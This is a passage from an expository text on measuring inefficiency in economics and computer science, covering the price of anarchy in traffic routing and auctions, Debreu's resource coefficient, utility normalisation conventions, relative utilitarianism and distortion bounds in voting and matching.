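The minimum is therefore at least C/4 + C/2 = 3C/4. In Pigou's example, the half of the drivers who take the shortcut contribute 1/4, and the half who take the highway contribute 1/2.

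Step 2 works only if b is not negative, so the proof depends on the zero point of the time scale. Suppose we subtract 0.7 hours from every driver's time in Pigou's example. Nobody changes route, but the average is now 0.3 hours in equilibrium and 0.05 hours at best, so the ratio is 6. If the numbers were vNM utilities, the new ones would represent the drivers' preferences as well as the old ones. They are impossible as driving times, because with half the traffic on the shortcut, its users would have negative driving times.

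Roughgarden and Tardos also apply the theorem to a weight that hangs from a network of strings and springs, with force in place of traffic and length in place of delay. Cutting a taut string can make the weight rise, much as closing a road can sometimes speed up traffic. By the theorem, the weight always stays at least 3/4 of its original distance below the support.

### Where the trip begins

Gonczarowski and Segev give three reasons why the 4/3 bound has a clear meaning. We can add driving times across people, because a minute is the same unit for all of them. We can compare differences within a network, because cutting the total by five minutes is the same improvement from any starting outcome. If we accept zero driving time as a meaningful reference point, we can also compare fractions across networks, so an equilibrium at 4/3 of the minimum is, in a precise sense, equally bad in a village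 and in a city.

Comparing fractions across networks is the least reliable of these. Suppose all the drivers in Pigou's example first have to use the same access road, which always takes an hour. This doesn't change their choice between the highway and the shortcut, but the average trip now takes 2 hours in equilibrium and 1¾ hours at best. The price of anarchy therefore falls from 4/3 to 8/7, even though selfish routing still adds 15 minutes to the average trip.

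This example follows Shilov and colleagues, who argue that a measure of inefficiency on the two parallel roads should not depend on where trips started or on delays that drivers have built up outside the network under study. As with winnings and final wealth, both ratios have a clear meaning. But a government that ranked towns by the price of anarchy would improve routing first in the town without the access road, even though better routing would save the same time in both.

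The bound of 4/3 for the whole class still holds. An access road with a fixed delay of an hour is a road with a = 0 and b = 1, so the theorem already covers the longer network, whose ratio of 8/7 is below 4/3. Only subtracting a fixed delay could push a ratio above 4/3, and the class contains no roads with negative delays.

### Whose minutes count

A lost minute can matter more for some vehicles than for others. Suppose a tenth of the vehicles in Pigou's example are ambulances, and we count a minute in an ambulance as 100 ordinary minutes. If all drivers choose the fastest road, they still all take the shortcut and spend an hour on it, so the weighted total is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 = 10.9. The best plan reserves the shortcut for the ambulances, which would then need only 6 minutes, and the weighted total would be 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

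The price of anarchy is now 10.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 5.7. If the ambulances were fewer and more urgent, it could rise without limit. The theorem still holds because it is about total driving time, but we can read its 4/3 as a bound on lost welfare only if a minute matters equally to everyone.

The same person may not value every minute equally. Someone with a train to catch may not care whether the drive takes 20 minutes or 30, but care a lot whether it takes 30 or 40. That person would prefer 30 minutes for certain to an even chance of 20 or 40, although the average is the same. Minutes are then not a vNM utility, and adding up expected minutes misrepresents even this one driver's preferences.

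Transport planners often convert minutes into money using each traveller's value of time, the amount that person would pay to save a minute. Shilov and colleagues distinguish business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers by value of time, but warn that relying only on such valuations can oversimplify welfare. A business traveller may value time highly because an employer is paying.

Shilov and colleagues give an example in which two travellers share a small network and a planner is considering a toll of 4 on the congested road. They measure each traveller's saving against the highest cost at which that person would still make the trip. If we add the savings, the toll raises the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086. If we multiply them, the toll lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057. If we count only the smaller saving, the price of anarchy is 1.143 with or without the toll. The roads and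 the travellers are the same in all three calculations, so the planner has to decide how to compare the travellers before deciding on the toll.

### Auctions and the value of a euro

In a first-price auction, every bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays that bid. A bidder who values the item at v and bids b gains v − b by winning and nothing by losing. Social welfare is the winner's value for the item, regardless of the price, because the seller receives whatever the winner pays.

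The item can go to someone who doesn't value it most, because bidders bid less than their values. Suppose one bidder is known to value a painting at 1 million euros, while a rival's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to 1 million. The first bidder bids low, hoping for a bargain, and varies the bid to stay unpredictable. In one equilibrium of this auction, a rival who values the painting at 750,000 euros bids about 667,000 and wins 55 per cent of the time.

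Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, showed that if bidders' values are independent, expected welfare in every equilibrium of a first-price auction is at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86 per cent, of the expected highest value. No larger fraction holds for all such auctions.

A weaker bound of one half has a short proof when the bidders' values are fixed. Suppose Ana has the highest value, v, and let p be the winning bid in equilibrium. Ana could bid v/2 instead. If this bid wins, she gains v/2, which is at least v/2 − p. If it loses, somebody else has bid at least v/2, so v/2 − p is at most zero, and she gets zero. Either way she gets at least v/2 − p, so her equilibrium strategy must do at least as well on average. The seller receives p, and the other bidders cannot end up below zero on average, since they could bid nothing. Adding these amounts shows that welfare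 is at least v/2.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) contains a proof, also based on bidders' best responses, that raises the bound from one half to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, and allows for random values. Jin and Lu instead found the exact figure by narrowing down what the worst auction must look like. That auction has one bidder with a fixed value of 1 and many weaker bidders, none with a value above 0.73. Each weaker bidder has almost no chance of winning, but together they win often enough to cause the loss.

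The short proof measures welfare in euros, which requires three assumptions. When we added Ana's gain to the seller's revenue, we counted a euro equally for both of them. We also treated utility as linear in money, so a bidder is indifferent between 50 euros for certain and an even chance of 100 euros or nothing. Finally, we gave every losing bidder a utility of zero.

This zero is natural for someone who loses the bidding for a painting and goes home with the same money as before, but less natural for a phone company that will have to close if it fails to win a radio licence. In the model, the item is also worthless to the seller. Suppose a painting goes to a bidder who values it at 87,000 euros when someone else values it at 100,000. The auction has achieved 87 per cent of the highest value. But if the seller values the painting at 80,000 euros, the sale created a gain of 7,000 out of a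 possible 20,000, or 35 per cent.

The common unit is harder to defend than the zero. Suppose a rich patient with a mild illness bids 900 euros for the last dose of a drug, and a poor patient with a severe illness can raise only 300. If welfare is measured in euros, selling the dose to the rich patient achieves 100 per cent of the possible welfare. Kaldor might have replied that the rich patient could compensate the poor one, but an auction does not include that payment.

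### When people share a unit

Luce and Raiffa thought that comparisons of utility between people lacked an "outside thing" that both people could measure. In the auction model, money serves as that outside thing, because an extra euro adds 1 to everyone's utility, however much they already have. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when anything other than money could serve the same purpose.

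They require two things of a good used as one person's unit: more of it must always be better, and adding the same amount to two alternatives must never change which one the person prefers. Money often fails the second requirement. Someone may prefer a small flat with 20,000 euros in savings to a large flat with none, but prefer the large flat once an inheritance adds 200,000 euros to both options.

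If a good meets both requirements, there is a utility function, unique up to an added constant, that rises by t whenever the person receives t more units of the good. Caradonna and Raines call several people's utilities comparable if one good can serve as the unit for all of them. They prove that a planner who treats everyone alike, meets conditions like Arrow's and uses only this common unit must rank outcomes by total utility.

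The good can be any consistent way of changing one situation into another, even one people can't buy, as long as everyone likes the change. Examples are a proportional increase in everything a household consumes and a shift of probability from bad prizes to good ones. If two people are dividing a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share, every change that helps one hurts the other, so they have no common unit in this sense.

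Many changes would benefit both Row and Column, which makes it hard to choose one as the unit. Suppose they face a lottery that could produce any of the four outcomes of their game. Moving one percentage point of probability from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each player's expected utility by 0.02. Using this shift as the unit gives their original payoffs equal weight, and mutual cooperation then has the highest total.

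But we could also move the percentage point of probability from mutual defection to an even gamble between mutual cooperation and Row's lone defection. This raises Row's expected utility by 0.03 and Column's by 0.005. Both players also prefer this change, so it can serve as a unit. Using it gives Column's original payoffs six times the weight of Row's, and Column's lone defection then has the highest total.

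Caradonna and Raines accept that a planner needs economic or ethical reasons to choose among the available units. They do not claim that equal numbers correspond to equal amounts of felt well-being. Their theory also does not set a zero point, so it can justify a ranking by total utility but not a bound expressed as a fraction.

Their theory is more restrictive about money than one might expect. Economists often measure a household's welfare by the income that would make it equally well off at fixed reference prices. Caradonna and Raines construct an example with three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Reform A raises the price of one good and reform B raises the price of another. If we add up the income measures, the households lose 1.55 under A and 1.31 under B, so B looks better. If the unit is instead a proportional increase in a household's whole consumption,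 they lose 0.65 under A and 0.88 under B, so A looks better.

They reject the income measures because no common unit can express all three households' measures. If a household consumes one unit of each good, then for any small change in its consumption, six times the gain on the first measure, minus nine times the gain on the second, plus four times the gain on the third, is zero. A common unit would have to raise all three measures by the same amount, but if each rose by 1, that sum would be 6 − 9 + 4 = 1 instead of zero.

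This shows that the income measures are inconsistent with any single unit, but not that A is the fairer reform. The third household has twice the income of each of the others, and the proportional unit counts a one per cent rise in consumption equally for every household. Someone could reasonably want to give the poorer households more weight than that.

### Debreu's coefficient

Inefficiency can be measured as a ratio of resources rather than welfare. In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization* (1951), the economist Gérard Debreu proposed a measure of the "dead loss" in an economy that is not Pareto efficient. His coefficient requires no comparison of utilities. It is the smallest fraction of the available resources that could keep everyone as well off as they are now.

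Ben still values a loaf as much as three cheeses, and Cleo a cheese as much as three loaves. Suppose their village now has 10 loaves and 10 cheeses, and each of them gets 5 of both. Ben's share is worth 3 × 5 + 5 = 20 cheeses to him, and Cleo's is worth 20 loaves to her. Ben would be just as happy with 6⅔ loaves and no cheese, and Cleo with 6⅔ cheeses and no bread. Two thirds of the food is the least that would keep them both as happy as they are, so the coefficient is 2/3.

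To calculate this, we only had to know which baskets Ben and Cleo consider as good as their present ones. We could square Ben's utilities, triple them or add 100 to them, and he would accept the same baskets. We can therefore compute the coefficient, which is a ratio, from ordinal preferences alone, without lotteries. Its zero point is having no bread or cheese at all. We don't need an exchange rate between bread and cheese either, because we shrink the supplies of both in the same proportion.

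However, the coefficient depends on which resources we include. Suppose the village also has 80 kilos of rice, shared equally, and a kilo of rice is worth one cheese to Ben and one loaf to Cleo. Each now has a basket worth 60. With a fraction r of all the supplies, we could give Ben the bread, Cleo the cheese and each of them half the rice, which would be worth 30r + 40r = 70r to each. This reaches 60 when r is 6/7. The rice has the same effect as the access road. Ben and Cleo misallocate exactly as much bread and cheese as before, but the coefficient has risen from 2/3 to 6/7.

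The coefficient also ignores distribution. If Ben had all the food and Cleo had none, the coefficient would be 1, because any cut in supplies would hurt Ben. To call this outcome worse than the equal split, which scores only 2/3, we would need to compare Ben's welfare with Cleo's.

Economists still use the coefficient, sometimes alongside a measure based on utility. *When Do Markets Work?* (Li, Zenou and Zhou, 2026) studies markets in which people's consumption affects others, as when someone enjoys a neighbour's garden. In one example with two consumers and two goods, the first consumer gets 70 per cent as much benefit from the second's consumption of one good as from her own. She buys too much of this good, and both would be better off if she traded some of it to the second consumer for the other good. If both goods matter equally and each consumer starts with one unit of each, the coefficient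 is about 0.96, so the market wastes just under 4 per cent of its resources.

Li and colleagues also measure the gap between weighted total utility in equilibrium and the highest weighted total possible with the same resources. Debreu's coefficient measures the same inefficiency by how far resources could fall while everyone's utility stays fixed. Li and colleagues show that both losses disappear under the same condition. Roughly, the pattern of who affects whom, counting indirect effects, must be the same for every good. The size of the utility gap depends on the weights we give people, whereas Debreu's coefficient doesn't use weights.

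Debreu suggested reading his coefficient as a percentage of national income. This is easy to understand, but the percentage measures resources rather than welfare. *Individual and Collective Welfare in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) describes economies in which people face many possible futures, such as good and bad harvests in different regions. In such economies, an inefficiency that looks large by Debreu's measure may leave little scope for improving welfare by changing total consumption.

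### Doubling the traffic

Computer scientists also use resources to describe inefficiency when a welfare ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the shortcut in Pigou's example takes x¹⁰ hours instead of x. The shortcut then takes almost no time until most drivers use it, but it still takes an hour if everyone does. Everyone still takes it in equilibrium. The best plan sends 79 per cent of drivers along it, and the average trip takes 0.28 hours, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. This ratio grows without limit as the power of x increases.

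Roughgarden and Tardos found that, in any network where delays are never negative and never fall as traffic rises, total driving time in equilibrium is at most the lowest possible total for twice as many drivers. In the example, the equilibrium total is 1, and the lowest total for double the traffic is 1.28 because the extra drivers would have to use the highway. More generally, the equilibrium total is at most 1/γ times the lowest possible total for 1 + γ times the traffic.

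The comparison is between total travel times, so it is less favorable to selfish drivers than it may sound. The 1.28 hours are spread over twice as many drivers, who average 0.64 hours on the road, while each equilibrium driver spends an hour.

*Resource Augmentation* (2020) restates the result for a fixed number of drivers who get better roads. A road whose delay was c(x) at traffic x now has delay c(x/2)/2. Selfish drivers on the improved roads spend no more time in total than perfectly coordinated drivers on the old ones. For a queue that can serve u users per minute, a standard formula for the delay is 1/(u − x). The improved delay is 1/(2u − x), the same as for a queue with twice the capacity. An engineer can therefore match or beat optimal routing on the original network by doubling the capacity of every link, without directing anyone. This method suits computer networks better than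 highways, because a road that takes an hour even when empty would have to take half an hour, and adding lanes doesn't shorten the empty-road travel time.

These comparisons depend on the zero point even though their factor is 1. If we subtract 0.7 hours from every driver's time in the example, the equilibrium total falls from 1 to 0.3. The total for twice as many drivers falls by 1.4, from 1.28 to −0.12, so the bound fails. Resource augmentation also requires adding one driver's minutes to another's. Debreu's coefficient avoids this by keeping every person at least as well off, but it needs resources that we can scale down. Neither method applies to an election for mayor, which has no traffic to double and no resources to reduce.

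## Fixing the scale by each person's best and worst outcome

In work on elections and on assigning objects to people, researchers usually supply the missing unit and zero by convention. Under the unit-range convention, each person's worst outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. We can convert any vNM utility function u to this scale:

normalised utility of x = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

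The interviewer who recorded Ana's three holidays as 50, 140 and 200 would rescale them to 0, 0.6 and 1. Anyone else who knew her choices among lotteries would get the same three numbers.

Under the unit-sum convention, each person's utilities add up to 1. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) describes this as giving every voter an equal pool of "utility points" to distribute. Ana's numbers become 0, 0.375 and 0.625. But the sum alone does not fix the zero, because 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45 also add up to 1 and represent the same preferences. The paper assumes that utilities are never negative, which presupposes a zero. To get a zero from preferences, we also have to set each person's worst outcome to 0.

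The unit-sum scale also depends on how many good outcomes are on the list. If Ana's travel agent adds a second week in the mountains, exactly as good as the first, the utility of each mountain week falls from 0.625 to 0.385. Ana then has less influence on a group decision, only because an option was duplicated. Adding a duplicate does not change any utilities on the unit-range scale.

### Relative utilitarianism

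Relative utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's unit-range utilities. In the game between Row and Column, both players' payoffs run from 0 to 5, so we divide them all by 5. The total is then 1.2 under mutual cooperation, 1 when only one player defects and 0.4 under mutual defection. The price of anarchy is still 3, and it stays at 3 if we triple Row's payoffs or add 100 to them before normalising, because the normalisation undoes both changes.

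Sen's theorem does not rule out this method, because the method violates his third condition. The ranking of two outcomes can depend on a third if the third is somebody's best or worst outcome. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that any comparison of people based on their preferences has to depend on other outcomes in this way. To establish that Ana prefers x to y more strongly than Ben prefers y to x, we need to know how each of them compares x and y with other outcomes.

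Dhillon and Mertens therefore weakened Arrow's axioms, chiefly by letting social preferences respond to the intensity of individual preferences, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weaker axioms. They replaced Arrow's independence condition with one that *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) calls independence of redundant alternatives. Roughly, it requires that removing a redundant option not change how society ranks the rest, where an option is redundant if some lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good for everybody.

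Edi Karni took a different route in 1998. He assumed that a lottery between a person's best and worst outcomes gives everyone the same utility if the chance of the best is the same. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, have since found a simpler argument, which starts from Harsanyi's theorem that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose that replacing q with p raises Ana's unit-range utility by 0.2, lowers Ben's by 0.2 and leaves everyone else indifferent. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent too. Harsanyi's weights must then satisfy

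0.2 × w(Ana) − 0.2 × w(Ben) = 0

so the two weights are equal. If the same kind of conflict is possible between any two people, all the weights are equal.

Segal (2000), in *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, considers how to divide a stock of goods. His key axiom is that giving everything to one person is equally bad whoever that person is. If getting nothing has utility 0, Ana's weight times her utility from the whole stock must equal Ben's weight times his. Each person's weight is therefore the inverse of the most utility they could get.

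In the village with 10 loaves and 10 cheeses, the whole stock is worth 40 cheeses to Ben and 40 loaves to Cleo. Suppose these values are also their vNM utilities. Giving Ben the bread and Cleo the cheese scores 30/40 + 30/40 = 1.5. Splitting everything equally scores only 1, the same as giving it all to one of them. So Segal's axiom makes all dictatorships equally bad, but not necessarily worse than an equal division.

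All of these arguments include an assumption that people's ranges matter equally, or something close to it. Karni and Weymark say that this is a normative judgement and does not follow from preferences. They treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ, and they cite Robbins, who had defended equal capacity as an ethical principle. The principle is appealing as an answer to Robbins's Brahmin. But people with equal capacities can have unequal stakes in a particular decision. If a town is choosing where to build a clinic, the best and worst sites may differ by a two-minute walk for Ana and by years of life for Ben, but both differences count as 1.

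Dhillon and Mertens avoid this problem by requiring a set of alternatives wide enough to include the best and worst that could happen to each person. This makes it more plausible to treat everyone's range as equal, but applying the method to a mayoral election would require describing those extremes for every voter.

### One ranking, many ratios

Even if we accept the axioms, they justify only a ranking. Gonczarowski and Segev list several measures of inefficiency that all rank outcomes the same way relative utilitarianism does. In the table below, U is the sum of unit-range utilities in the original game, which has two players and four outcomes.

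| Measure of inefficiency | Mutual cooperation | Mutual defection | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − U | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 2 − U + 4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 1.17 |
| 2² − U² | 2.56 | 3.84 | 1.5 |
| (2 − U)/4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |

The 4 in the second and fourth rows is the number of outcomes. The last measure gives the same ratio as the first in this game, but it can reverse a comparison with a game that has more outcomes. We could also divide the squares of the totals, which would turn the price of anarchy from 3 into 9. The axioms of Dhillon and Mertens, of Karni and of Segal support all of these measures equally, so they give us no reason to report one ratio instead of another. Gonczarowski and Segev note that a variant of their own axioms determines one index with this ranking, up to the choice of unit, but that index measures a loss of welfare, not a fraction of it.

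### An option that nobody would choose

Arrow considered the 0-to-1 scale in 1951 and called the resulting rule "extremely unsatisfactory", because adding or removing options that nobody wants can change the ranking of the others. For example, suppose Row gets a third strategy, sabotage, which gives Row −15 and Column 0 whatever Column does. Row would never use it, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. With the original payoffs, the price of anarchy is still 3.

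Row's worst outcome is now −15, so to put Row's payoffs on the unit-range scale, we add 15 and then divide by 20. We still divide Column's payoffs by 5.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Row, normalised | Column, normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Only Column defects | 0, 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
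| Row sabotages | −15, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimum has moved from mutual cooperation to Column defecting alone, and the price of anarchy has fallen from 3 to 1.75 ÷ 1 = 1.75. On the unit-sum scale, with each player's worst outcome at 0, the price of anarchy would be 2.25.

Row's range has grown from 5 to 20, so each of Row's original units counts for a quarter as much. This change alone moves the optimum and would raise the price of anarchy to 4. Row's zero point has also dropped to −15, which adds 0.75 to Row's utility in every other outcome and brings the price of anarchy down to 1.75. Milder sabotage would also have moved the optimum, as long as it gave Row less than −2.5.

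Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use Pearce's kindergarten example to defend a role for outside options. Option x gives four children one extra toy each, and option y saves a fifth child's life. If these are the only options, each child assigns 1 to the one they prefer and 0 to the other, so relative utilitarianism is a majority vote and x wins by 4 to 1. The result changes if we add four imaginable outcomes, in each of which a different one of the other four children dies. Those four children then assign close to 1 to both x and y, while the fifth still assigns 0 to x and 1 to y, so y wins by almost 5 to 4.

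Peitler and Schlag separate two demands that Arrow had combined. One is that preferences over unavailable options must not matter, and the other is that removing an option from the menu must not change how society ranks the rest. Their axioms lead to a 0-to-1 scale over all conceivable outcomes if we relax the first demand, and over the current menu if we relax the second. In both cases an option can affect the ranking only if it is better or worse for somebody than all the others. Sabotage can affect it because it is worse for Row than any lottery over the original four outcomes.

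The kindergarten example works because we added a disaster for every child who lacked one. In the game, only Row has a disaster. If Column can also sabotage, losing 15 and leaving Row with 0 (or −15 if Row sabotages too), the totals become 1.8 for mutual cooperation, 1.75 for a lone defection and 1.6 for mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is the optimum again, but the price of anarchy is now 1.8 ÷ 1.6 = 1.125. Including a disaster for both players repairs the ranking but makes the inefficiency look even smaller, because the zero is further away. Gonczarowski and Segev avoid such effects by measuring each person's range over the Pareto frontier only. Unit-range utilities are still widely used, although Fleurbaey and Zuber remark in *Fair Utilitarianism* that economists have criticised them almost as often as they have used them.

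### What rankings conceal in an election

Computer scientists rely on these conventions most heavily when they study voting. In most elections, ballots contain at most a ranking of the candidates, so the winner may be far from the candidate with the highest total utility. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of this loss. The distortion of a voting rule is

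distortion = worst case of (highest total utility of any candidate ÷ total utility of the winner)

where the worst case covers all possible ballots and all utilities that agree with them. If the rule involves chance, we use the winner's expected total.

Without normalisation, the distortion can be unlimited even with two voters. Ana prefers candidate a to candidate b, and Ben prefers b to a. Suppose the rule elects a, Ana's utilities are 1 for a and 0 for b, and Ben's are 0 for a and 1,000 for b. The ratio of b's total utility to a's is then 1,000, and we can replace 1,000 with any larger number without changing either ballot. If the rule elects b, we give the large number to Ana and the 1 to Ben.

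On the unit-range scale, each voter gives 1 to one candidate and 0 to the other, so the ratio is 1 whoever wins. On the unit-sum scale, Ana may be almost indifferent, giving 0.51 to a and 0.49 to b, while Ben gives 0 to a and 1 to b. If a wins, the winner's total is 0.51 and b's is 1.49, a ratio of about 2.9, which approaches 3 as Ana's preference weakens. Depending on the scale, the same two ballots are therefore consistent with no loss, a nearly threefold loss or an unlimited one.

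A lottery bounds the distortion even without normalisation, but the bound is weak. Drawing one of m candidates at random gives the best candidate a 1/m chance of winning, so the distortion is at most m. Boutilier and colleagues show that no rule can guarantee distortion of a lower order than m. When every candidate is some voter's favourite, at least one candidate has at most a 1/m chance of winning, and that candidate's supporter may be the only voter who cares much about the result.

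### Bounds with equal pools of points

With unit-sum utilities, even plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, has a finite distortion. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) proves this briefly. With m candidates and n voters, the winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters. Each of them gives the winner a utility of at least 1/m, so the winner's total is at least n/m². No candidate's total exceeds n, so the distortion is at most m², or 100 with ten candidates. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), no rule without randomness can improve on plurality by more than a constant factor.

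Rules that choose the winner partly at random can reduce the distortion to the order of √m. To see why they cannot go lower, suppose there are 100 candidates and the voters form ten equal groups, each with a different favourite. At least one of the ten favourites has at most a 10 per cent chance of winning. Suppose its supporters give it all their points, while everyone else spreads their points evenly. Its total is then at least n/10, while the other candidates get at most n/100 each. The winner's expected total is at most 3n/100, so the distortion is at least 10/3.

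These bounds can favour rules that few people would choose. With four candidates, the Borda count gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last. Suppose three voters rank the candidates, from best to worst, abcd, cbda and dbac. Candidate b wins with 6 points, and the others have 4 each. But if every voter cares only about their first choice, b's total utility is zero and the distortion is infinite. Plurality would avoid this by counting only first places, but that is a weak reason to prefer it, since b may well be an excellent compromise. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds that distortion agrees better with such intuitions if voters' rankings reflect their utilities with some random error.

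The convention can also change how fast a bound grows, and neither convention always gives the smaller bound. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) compares results for strategyproof rules, under which no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. With m candidates, the lowest possible distortion is of order √(m log m) for unit-sum utilities and m^(2/3) for unit-range utilities, which is larger when m is large. The order is reversed in *Improving Welfare in One-sided Matching using Simple Threshold Queries* (2020), where a central planner assigns n objects after asking each person one simple question about each object. Welfare is then guaranteed to be within a factor of order n^(2/3) of the best possible for unit-sum utilities, and of order √n for unit-range utilities.

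### Bounds with distances

A second branch of this research replaces utilities with distances. Voters and candidates are points in a space, perhaps of political positions, and a voter's loss is their distance to the winner. Distances have a natural zero and the same unit for everybody. They also rule out the extreme case in which only Ben cares, because no voter's distances to a and b can differ by more than the distance between a and b.

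Suppose half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, and a wins. In the worst case, b's supporters stand where b does, while a's supporters are almost halfway between the two. If a and b are 2 apart, the distances for each pair of opposing voters add up to 2 + 1 = 3 with a and 0 + 1 = 1 with b. The distortion is therefore at least 3 for any rule without randomness. A coin toss gives an expected total distance of 2, so no rule that uses chance can get the distortion below 2.

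The lowest distortion that a voting rule without randomness can guarantee is 3. *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) recounts how the best known guarantee fell from 5 in 2015 to about 4.24 in 2019 and to 3 in 2020. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) notes that 3 is also the worst-case distortion of a candidate who would beat every other in a two-way majority vote.

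No voting rule that uses chance can guarantee a distortion below 2.1126, the best lower bound so far. Researchers had hoped to reach 2 until two teams showed that this is impossible. The first rule clearly below 3 came in 2024, with a distortion of 2.753. Two researchers independently lowered this to 2.5, according to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), and *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) lowered it to 2.1441. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) report in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* that the record was 2.1248 by November 2026. They worry that rules using chance may give a chance to candidates whom most voters find unacceptable, and show that a lottery between just two candidates is enough to get below 3.

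Using distances makes these figures much lower than the unit-sum ones, and they no longer grow with the number of candidates. But the ratio still depends on the zero point. If every voter in the example lives at the end of a private road of length 1, each distance rises by 1 and the ratio falls from 3/1 to 5/3, although nobody's ranking changes. As with the access road in traffic, the bound still holds because distances can grow in this way but cannot become negative.

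### Random serial dictatorship

Many universities and cities assign rooms or flats by random serial dictatorship. They put people in a random order, and each person in turn takes their favourite of the remaining objects. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, proved that with n people and n objects, the method's expected total utility is always at least a constant times 1/√n of the maximum, under both the unit-range and the unit-sum conventions. No other method that uses only rankings, or that prevents people from gaining by lying, has a guarantee that shrinks more slowly as n grows.

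An example in which 100 people rank 100 flats in the same order shows where the loss comes from. Ninety people care almost only about the top flat. The other ten like all of the top ten flats almost equally and see little value in the rest. On the unit-range scale, the best assignment gives the top ten flats to these ten people, for a total of about 10. Random serial dictatorship gives everyone an equal chance of each flat, because their rankings are the same. Each of the ten then has a 10 per cent chance of a flat they like, and each of the ninety has a 1 per cent chance of the top flat. The expected total is about 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, or about 19 per cent of the maximum.

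On the unit-sum scale, the ten people each divide one point among ten flats, so each flat is worth only 0.1 to them. The top flat is still worth 1 to each of the ninety. The best total is now 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and random serial dictatorship achieves 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1, or 53 per cent of it. Nobody's preferences have changed. The guarantee of order 1/√n holds on both scales because it describes the worst case as n grows, which can involve different preferences on each scale.

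Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues add that no truthful method of this kind has a useful guarantee without normalisation. If n people all want the same flat and one person's utility for it is far higher than everyone else's, a random order gives that person only a 1/n chance of getting it. Gonczarowski and Segev object that the 0-to-1 scale also depends on how people feel about objects they would not receive under any efficient assignment. They adapt the proof to their own scale, which uses only the Pareto frontier.

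### What a convention is good for

Aziz collects the reasons researchers give for normalising. Making each person's utilities add up to the same total resembles giving each person one vote. If people report their own utilities, normalising prevents someone from getting every object by claiming enormous values for all of them. Another reason, which he calls "somewhat 'self-serving'", is that there is little hope of proving a reasonable bound without some normalisation.

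That last reason is stronger than it sounds if the aim is to compare methods, because researchers who agree on a scale can test every voting rule against the same worst cases. If a lottery has distortion of order √m and plurality has distortion of order m², a designer who accepts equal pools of points can conclude that the lottery can protect voters much better. Because these figures describe worst cases, they don't show that an actual election with 100 candidates loses nine tenths of the available welfare.

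A result is more convincing when it holds under several conventions, as the 1/√n guarantee does. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues extend it to a third scale, on which a person's best object has utility 1 but the worst need not have utility 0. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) constructs voting rules that come close to the lowest possible distortion both with unit-sum utilities and with distances. A designer who uses one of these rules need not decide which model describes the voters better. But the same ballots also fit many scales outside these two conventions.

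Aziz proved that the factor by which everyone could gain at once never exceeds the welfare ratio, so a bound on normalised welfare also limits that factor. In the example with 100 flats, the 19 per cent therefore implies that no other way of assigning them could multiply everyone's expected utility by more than 5.3. This conclusion no longer depends on treating people's ranges as equal, but it still depends on measuring each person's utility from the flat they like least.

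## Measuring gains from a reference outcome and multiplying them

The conventions in the last section fix two points on each person's scale, a worst outcome and a best one. If we multiply people's gains instead of adding them, we need to fix only one point.

Choose a reference outcome r that everybody considers worse than the outcomes we want to compare. Person i's gain at outcome x is

g_i(x) = u_i(x) − u_i(r)

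and the Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, is

N(x) = g_1(x) × g_2(x) × … × g_n(x)

If we relabel person i's utilities as a_i u_i + b_i, the constant b_i cancels in the subtraction and the gain becomes a_i g_i(x). The product at every outcome is then a_1 × … × a_n times as large as before, and this factor cancels when we divide:

[a_1 … a_n × N(x)] / [a_1 … a_n × N(y)] = N(x) / N(y)

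In the game between Row and Column, suppose both players get 0 at the reference outcome. The product of their gains is 3 × 3 = 9 under mutual cooperation, 1 × 1 = 1 under mutual defection and 5 × 0 = 0 when only one player defects, so the price of anarchy is 9/1 = 9. If we triple Row's payoffs and then add 100, Row gets 100 at the reference outcome, 109 under mutual cooperation and 103 under mutual defection, so Row's gains are 9 and 3. Column's gains are still 3 and 1, so the price of anarchy is still 27/3 = 9.

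The ratio still requires vNM utilities. Squaring Row's payoffs, which preserves only their order, raises the ratio from 9 to 27. Shapley found a similar limit in bargaining, where a theory that meets certain minimal requirements can use cardinal utilities but not purely ordinal ones.

### From bargaining to social welfare

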